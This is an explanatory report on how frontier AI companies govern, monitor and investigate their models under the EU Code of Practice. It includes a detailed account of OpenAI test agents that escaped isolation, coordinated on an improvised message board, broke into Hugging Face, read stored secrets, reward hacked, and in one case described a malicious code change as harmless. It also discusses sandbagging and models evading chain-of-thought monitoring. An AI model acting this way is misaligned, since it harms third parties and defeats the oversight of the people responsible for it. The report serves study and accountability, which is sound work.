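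Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, big advances in capability now need approval from the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust, any of whom can veto them. This gives the Trust more power than if it were only told about decisions, and gives the chief science officer a formal role in judging the dangers.

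Anthropic's earlier record shows why a separate check is useful. After the first year under its policy, the company reported several lapses. For example, it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and the longer interval may have produced better tests, but it was assessing its own breaches and then relaxing a rule it had broken.

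### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

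The policy gives a more specific reason, which is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

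Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some further commitments apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. By April it reported having met two of the goals.

The argument is strong if a pause would leave the most dangerous work to less careful companies. That depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, how long it would stop, and whether its example or the publicity would move competitors or governments. Nobody has good evidence on these questions. Whatever the answers, the change also makes it harder for the company to resist commercial pressure, because people who want to stop can no longer point to a rule fixed in advance and have to win the argument instead.

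Anthropic responded in version 3.1 of the policy by adding that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though it would have had that freedom anyway. thezvi thinks the policy now rests mainly on trust, because the company can change its contents at any time.

Under the new definition, a model crosses the most serious threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due in part to automated research. The second test depends on forecasts and on estimates of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and honest executives could easily disagree about both.

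Anthropic still has obligations in Europe after dropping the promise. It has signed the Code, under which it may not release a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026 and lists no later version. The Framework is based on critical capability levels, points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards.

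When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case. The "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews it, and the model can become generally available only if that body approves, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. An earlier version of the Framework, from February 2025, gave Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of such bodies. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.)

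A forum called Launch Review gives final approval to Google's model releases, while separate reviews cover the many applications built on the models, according to the company's responsibility report (Google, 2026). Separate reviews make sense because an application can create risks that the model alone doesn't, for example by giving the model access to people's email. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google describes the council as complementing the launch reviews, which suggests that it doesn't decide on individual releases.

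The public learns about the result from a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limitations, but learns less about who made the decision or who could overrule the forum.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the Framework's safety case reviews beyond public releases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also began to decide explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. Both changes are improvements, and a company that has to write down that it accepts a risk will find it harder to claim later that nobody decided.

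An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better overall, partly because of its stronger security standard. But the review called the new governance section "thin" and noted that the Framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### How the companies compare with the Code

The companies' public documents cover oversight fairly well and assurance poorly.

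| Responsibility | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | **Documented.** The board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee for the company | **Documented.** The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | **Partly documented.** The AGI Futures Council combines managers with Alphabet directors |
| Ownership | **Partly documented.** Leadership decides on releases, but the Framework assigns no executive to each risk | **Partly documented.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made release decisions together | **Partly documented.** The Launch Review forum approves models |
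| Support and monitoring | **Partly documented.** The Safety Advisory Group advises, but the Framework identifies no executive separate from research and product | **Possible conflict.** The Responsible Scaling Officer appointed in 2024 is also chief science officer | **Partly documented.** A governance body reviews safety cases |
| Assurance | **Undisclosed.** The Framework mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit | **Partly documented.** Outside reviewers, whom the Trust approves, can examine Risk Reports | **Little disclosed** |

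Kaplan is the clearest example of one person holding potentially conflicting roles, because he is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, who has a stake in the company's research. Anthropic may have given the Code's monitoring role to a different executive, which would formally remove the conflict. But as Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan would still be judging the results of work he helps to lead.

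OpenAI's advisory group consists of company leaders, some of whom may run the work they assess. Google's council includes both directors and the managers they are supposed to supervise. Mixed groups like these contain people who understand the technology and can act on what they learn, but a person whose career depends on other members is less likely to give the group an uncomfortable opinion.

The AI Office may know more than the public does, because the unredacted Framework may name the holder of a role that appears undisclosed.

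### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, contain capability thresholds. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. Executives have less room to rationalise a release when a threshold is numerical, but the threshold helps only if the benchmark measures the real danger.

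Senior managers generally make the final decision. In the policies these companies published in 2025, Microsoft gave it to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta gave it to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards. xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, similar to the Code's idea of ownership. Amazon made its policy part of a company-wide programme for responsible AI.

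Meta has not signed the Code, so it is not obliged to follow the Code's division of roles. Mistral, the leading European developer, was not among METR's 12 companies. It has signed the Code, so it must assign the four responsibilities if one of its models reaches the stricter tier.

### Independent ratings

The most recent broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. A panel of reviewers gives each company letter grades. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. Mistral came last, despite being a European company and a signatory.

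For the institute's previous index, from December 2025, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. No company did especially well. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C.

A company's overall grade is only a rough guide to how well it divides responsibility, because the index also covers many other topics. In 2026, for instance, the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which have little to do with whether its risk officer is independent.

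The 2025 study that found no central risk function at any of 12 companies scored their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Governance was one of the four parts scored. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. By the study's calculation, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices their competitors have already written down. The study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

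The companies have said little about their grades. After the December 2025 index, Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

The Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. This would go further than the Code, which doesn't give a company's risk officer a veto. It would prevent a chief executive from approving a launch against the group's advice, but it would also make appointments to the group much more important, because the chief executive may still be able to choose its members.

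## How a model is monitored before and after release

The committees and officers that companies have set up need measurements to judge a model. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a signatory assesses risk continuously, from development until it takes the model off the market. It runs light tests during development, makes a full assessment before release and then monitors how the model behaves in use. If something undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it has to repeat the full assessment.

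### Checks during development

A signatory chooses trigger points in advance and tests the model at each one. According to the Code's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more computing power for each answer, or a new tool. These "lighter-touch" evaluations can be fully automated and need not meet the standards for a full assessment. If one produces a worrying result, the signatory must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment.

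METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, suggests testing a model at every doubling of effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better training methods). A model that ends up with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would go through three tests for the doublings alone. The template also suggests testing after each phase of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and before the company gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or lets it run significant internal operations. The tests before new access matter because a model can become more dangerous without further training, for example once it can run code on the internet.

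Google DeepMind checks new versions of a released model after a post-training run. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, looking at size, the kinds of data the model handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. The company does a new full assessment only if the version is meaningfully more capable and it believes the gain could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a general benchmark can miss a version that has improved mainly at hacking.

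Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. Each alert should be low enough that a model can't go from it to the critical level before the next full assessment. If a test score rises by about five points a month and the company runs full assessments every three months, the alert has to be at least 15 points below the critical level, and further below if progress speeds up. The company says it may test more often or move the alerts if this buffer becomes too small.

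Running automated tests at a few points takes fairly little computing power, but continuous monitoring can take a lot. eWeek reports that safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power OpenAI needs during development.

### The full assessment before release

In the full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks the model poses, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

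The tests have to meet a much higher standard than those during development. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for testing most risks with most methods. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

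OpenAI uses automated tests mainly to rule out dangers. A low score can show that a model is below a risk tier, but after a high score the company investigates further with human experts and more expensive outside tests. OpenAI also treats the abilities found in one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to get results from it.

But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the model did badly on purpose. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and signatories must use methods that make this less likely. METR suggests training the model further to raise its scores, which can bring out abilities it had held back. Providers should also tell evaluators about any signs of deliberate underperformance during training, including in early versions of the model. These measures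 can't fully exclude deliberate underperformance, so the model's behavior in real work after release is important evidence about whether the tests were right.

### What forces a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially weakened. The Code gives these examples:

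- a condition has come true under which the company had said its reasoning would no longer hold;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, perhaps through more training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
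- new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Because incidents with similar models count, a break-in by one company's model can oblige competitors to look again at their own.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before making the change available. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define, although its other intervals are more precise.

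| Task | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the Framework (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework or the company's adherence to it | None |
| Update the Model Report for the company's most capable models | At least every six months | The model hasn't changed since the last report; a more capable model will follow in less than a month; or the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk |
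| Give the AI Office the updated Framework | Within five business days of confirmation | None |
| Give the AI Office the updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation | Redactions that national security law requires; a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases, with an interim report |

Each six-monthly update requires another full assessment, although the company can reuse the parts that are still valid. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a similar schedule, with Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*.

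In the yearly Framework assessment, the company checks whether its procedures suit the way it expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months. It also lists every time it has broken the Framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans remedies for any breach that might happen again.

The five-day deadline allows some flexibility because an update counts as confirmed only once it has the approvals that the company's own rules require. Slow internal approval therefore also delays when the AI Office receives the update. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are separate and don't depend on a new Model Report.

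The exception for similarly safe models lets companies skip full testing of, for example, a smaller and cheaper version of a flagship model. The new model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. A reference model has normally been through the full process, but models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify, so some may never have been assessed this way. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or fully assess the models that depended on it, which is a long time if the reason was a newly discovered danger.

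### What monitoring after release is for

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A company that builds products on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products. The Code lists 11 example methods. Signatories must take them into account but do not have to use all of them.

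For some risks, providers have to rely mainly on this monitoring. OpenAI thinks harmful manipulation, such as an influence campaign, may be easier to address by watching how people use a model than by testing it before release. Its public framework gives no measurable tiers for that risk and describes the approach as exploratory. Yet the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, including manipulation. OpenAI may have tiers in the version that only the AI Office sees. METR left the tier for manipulation blank in its template, which suggests a good threshold is hard to write.

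### Reports from users and outsiders

Users and outsiders can report problems through feedback buttons, anonymous channels, incident forms and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as one of two pillars, alongside the company's own detection systems.

People are good at noticing harm that software misses, and they may see what happened after a conversation ended. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A network in Cambodia had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI could see how the scammers had used its model, and WhatsApp was well placed to see them contact victims.

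User reports can't reveal much about misuse that everyone involved wants to hide, such as when someone gets a model's help with a weapon. An ordinary user also won't notice a slight change in the model's behaviour that becomes alarming only across a million conversations.

### Usage logs and account bans

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can search inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. It usually relies on classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) and on staff who investigate what the classifiers flag. Anthropic (2026) reports its enforcement results every six months, and the figures have grown substantially.

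| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 3 percent | About 11 percent |

The earlier figures come from Anthropic (2025). The more than sixteenfold rise in bans doesn't show that dangerous use rose as much. The 2026 page mentions violations of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, while the 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy, so the two totals may not count the same things. User growth and stricter detection would also raise the figure. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that the company now bans more people by mistake, or that it reviews appeals more carefully. Most banned users never appealed, so the overall error rate is unknown. The share of misuse that the company catches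 is also unknown, because nobody can count undetected cases.

Automated detection works best on material that has already been identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, a type of content that the Code mentions among its examples of risks. It made 12,614 of these reports after matching files against known material and only 2,018 after a classifier flagged new material. The gap may exist because much of the material in circulation is old. Still, systemic risks are harder to detect by matching, because there is no library of past AI-assisted catastrophes to compare a request with.

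A list of warning signs can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, the harder work of getting from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that the company scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

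That rise may partly reflect how Anthropic chose the cases. It picked accounts with enough detail to map the attackers' techniques, and complex operations probably leave more detail. The finding about warning signs doesn't depend on the trend, however. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use, but the least skilled people in the study used about 16 and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored operation from November 2025 used 30, a number similar to that of many medium-risk attackers, yet received the maximum risk score because the model had done most of the work autonomously. The more durable sign was the software attackers had built around the model to let it carry out one stage after another with little human input.

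Providers also have to act on logs quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model through the key owner's account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Activity on a stolen key can look like a legitimate customer's. The report also describes attackers who used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A provider that reviews such activity once a week would learn about that attack far too late to stop it.

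Only one of these cases involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This is somewhat reassuring, and the company credits strong safeguards on those models with limiting harmful hacking. But the report describes the most notable cases the company found, so it can't show how often misuse happens or rule out misuse that went unnoticed.

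### Customer privacy

The more a provider records, the better it can connect requests that look harmless on their own. A person who asks one question about a pathogen each week for two months may stand out only if the provider still has all eight questions. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and businesses upload confidential documents. Keeping these records for a long time exposes them to staff, hackers and courts.

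Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and announced in April 2026 that it had finished. This goal suggests the company thought that keeping too little data, or keeping it too briefly, weakened its safeguards.

The Code proposes "privacy-preserving logging" and the analysis of metadata, such as when and how heavily an account uses the model. A provider can also have software group similar conversations and show analysts only a description of each large group. This is a sensible way to learn that thousands of people have started using a model for something new. It is much less useful for finding a single dangerous person, whose conversations may be grouped with many others, so somebody eventually has to look at an individual account. Anthropic doesn't break down its ban figures by method of detection, so readers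 can't tell from them how well the more private methods work.

### Public sources and downloadable models

Providers can look for traces of their models in places such as software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, which can show whether misuse had any effect. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators checked what one user had told ChatGPT against public activity online. They found activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described, aimed at people in China and at dissidents and critics around the world. The ChatGPT logs alone couldn't have shown whether the user was describing real operations.

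Public sources also help because a provider's own logs don't show what its users do with other companies' models. Threat activity is seldom confined to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, and attackers may use different models for different steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and give each provider only one.

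Malware may become less useful as evidence. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools, and rewrite any detected tools until they no longer were. Investigators who search for known malicious code will find less of it if attackers can replace it this easily.

Public evidence matters most when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the provider can't see inputs, outputs or accounts, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The provider still has to monitor the model under the Code, but it has to rely on public sources, voluntary reports, research and what it can see in its own products. If it discovers an unacceptable risk, it can stop offering the model, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded.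 The Code defines post-market monitoring as ending when the provider retires the model from the market, although other people may keep using it for years.

The most useful precaution therefore comes before release. The Code suggests keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. This gives the provider some months of logs to learn from, though the logs won't show what people would do with a version they had altered themselves.

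### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires the company to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' reasoning where it exists. The version with the fewest safeguards shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting around those safeguards. Similarly safe models are also exempt from this requirement.

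The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It generally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators but sets no minimum.

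Outside evaluators can find abilities and weaknesses that the company overlooked or didn't much want to look for. They can also keep testing as new tools and attack methods appear, which matters because a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. But they don't normally see customers' conversations, so they can show that an attack is possible but not whether anyone is carrying it out. And if a model behaves better when it detects a test, their tests will overstate how well it behaves in normal use, as will the company's own.

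### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Providers often hide it from users, so the Code lists it as something the provider itself can monitor. The chain of thought can reveal a plan that does not appear in the final answer. For example, a coding model might deliver a program that passes every test, while its chain of thought shows that it tampered with the tests.

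Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR advises companies not to train models directly to produce reasoning that looks well-behaved, because models may learn to hide their intentions instead of changing them. It also wants evaluators to know whether the company has summarised or altered the reasoning they see. Some future models may not produce reasoning that people can read. The Code lists a decline in the readability of a model's reasoning as an example of information that belongs in the Model Report.

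OpenAI accounts for this problem in its risk tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. But if they are roughly right, chain-of-thought monitoring becomes least reliable for the models that most need watching, and a company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning.

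### A worked risk-register entry

A risk register is a table in which a company records each risk, how it measures the risk and who must act. The Code doesn't require one, but a register is a practical way to connect monitoring with decisions. OpenAI's public framework describes its cyber tiers in words but omits the test scores that mark them, so outsiders can't see the version the company uses.

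The entry below is from Fennick, the imaginary company in the earlier example, which released its model on 6 July. The threshold for the next tier follows METR's template, in which a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

| Field | Entry on 1 September |
|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber offence: the model helps someone break into real organisations with little human effort |
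| Estimate | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Test indicator | Challenges solved out of 40, each of which takes a typical expert eight hours; the model solved 8 at release |
| Test threshold | Alert at 14; the next risk tier begins at 20 |
| Usage indicator | Accounts on which the model carried out several stages of an attack by itself |
| Usage threshold | One confirmed case against a real organisation |
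| Owner | Head of research |
| Monitored by | Chief risk officer |
| Next review | 1 October, then monthly, and before the model receives any new tool |
| Result that triggers escalation | Either indicator reaches its threshold |

Fennick set the alert at 14 to allow for improvement between reviews and for luck. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent on such challenges would solve 14 or more of these 40 in about one of every 50 runs of the test, so a result that high deserves attention but could be a fluke. The usage indicator counts autonomous attacks because Anthropic's study found that the number of techniques was a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker was.

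In early September, a free program that helps AI models plan long tasks appears online. Fennick tries the program with its own model, which now solves 15 of the 40 challenges. The model hasn't changed since July, but people can do more with it. On 14 September, after a repeat run gives a similar result, the risk officer escalates the finding and a full assessment begins.

The model hasn't reached the next tier, so Fennick may keep it on the market if the risks remain acceptable. But it must also act if it can foresee that they soon won't be. While the tests continue, Fennick limits how many hacking-related requests an account can make. The assessment takes 20 business days. The board's risk committee approves the updated Model Report on 12 October, and the AI Office must have access to it by 19 October. If Fennick had written the planning program itself and wanted to add it to the product,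 it would have had to finish the assessment and update the report first.

Fennick chose the challenges, the alert threshold and the review dates itself, which is a weakness of the whole system. It could have set the threshold at 19, or picked challenges of a type its model happens to be bad at. It could also raise the threshold after the model reaches it. Google DeepMind explicitly allows for this when it judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. There can be a good reason to do this, since people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off constantly, but a company could also do it just to keep a model on sale.

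The AI Office has some ways to check. Providers must justify their risk tiers in the Framework and record any change to them in its changelog. The Model Report must include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and the Office can ask for more samples. Five samples are too few to confirm a score, but they may be enough for an expert to notice that the challenges were too easy or that a bug ended the model's attempt early.

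## How incidents are detected, escalated and investigated inside the company

The Code's reassessments take weeks, but agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) can do serious damage within hours. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models eight days later.

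### The path of an alert

Companies divide the work differently, but an internal alert generally goes through eight stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Detection | Software, an employee or an outsider notices something unusual |
| Triage | Someone on call works out whether the problem is real and where it comes from |
| Severity rating | Staff judge how bad it is and how bad it could become |
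| Escalation | People with the authority and expertise to act hear about it |
| Containment | Staff stop the model, cut off its access or take systems offline |
| Notice | The company tells the people and organisations affected |
| Root-cause analysis | Investigators find out why it happened and why the safeguards failed |
| Corrective action | The company fixes the causes and decides whether the work can restart |

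The order can change. If a model may be attacking someone, staff should stop it before they finish arguing about the rating.

The severity rating usually determines who hears about the problem, yet the person who assigns it often knows very little at that point. Someone who judges by the harm so far will rate a model's failed escape as minor, while someone who considers what the model might do next could rate it as an emergency. Expertise also matters, since a security engineer will look for the network vulnerability and an alignment researcher will want to know why the model was looking for one.

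### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells a version of, played a smaller part.

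The behaviour had started two months earlier, in training, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed, and tried and failed to get out of its test environment to fetch them. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet.

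Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told. The leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

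OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The responders may have thought the activity was part of the hacking test, since such a test produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking. They also may not have known about the team's observation a month earlier. The day before the alert, agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, and they kept it for more than a week.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day, responders discovered the takeover and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were online again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

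The repair failed quickly partly because it dealt with the service and not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when it could reach the message board and the internet, and the model's agents soon found new ways to reach both. The staff who approved the restart had fixed a software flaw without finding out why the agents were looking for flaws.

In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, conceding in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have".

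### The break-in and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on another, unnamed service and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. They were looking for material to help them pass the test.

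Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time for activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nobody yet had a reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and had gained administrator access to a research cluster.

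On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in at its own company. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

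Hugging Face therefore heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began and four days after announcing it. Without the alert about OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face might have waited much longer.

Once responders understood the scale of the problem, teams from across OpenAI reported regularly to its executives. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were among the bodies that oversaw the later fixes, but OpenAI does not say when either first heard about the incident.

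Containment took more than a week. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down an overlooked version from the same family.

Some outsiders were unimpressed by how OpenAI told the public. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement more a PR exercise than an admission of fault. The August technical report is much more substantial and includes an unflattering timeline accurate to the minute.

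### Finding the causes

OpenAI investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour during part of the period. The terms let OpenAI set the study's scope and redact the report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work and handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own task to run experiments because the results would help the group.

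The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted the answers they already had.

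OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour:

- agents cheated to get a higher score, which researchers call reward hacking;
- they kept going on tasks that appeared impossible;
- they communicated without permission;
- they adopted goals from one another.

The 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

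Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score, which made it more likely to do something similar again. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one training run.

An investigation like this needs a lot of computing power. METR estimates that its work used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which were often unreliable. In one example from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, picked out by readers on the forum LessWrong, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described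 the change as harmless. The AI model that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. If models' summaries regularly make other models' behaviour look more innocent than it was, a company could investigate an incident thoroughly and still get the cause wrong.

### Why the records have to exist beforehand

OpenAI could reconstruct events from May only because it still had transcripts and system logs from that month. This is why recital 10 of the Code calls for such records to be kept in advance. OpenAI's response also destroyed some evidence, because rebuilding the shared service in early July wiped the message board, but responders had first saved a copy of the old storage.

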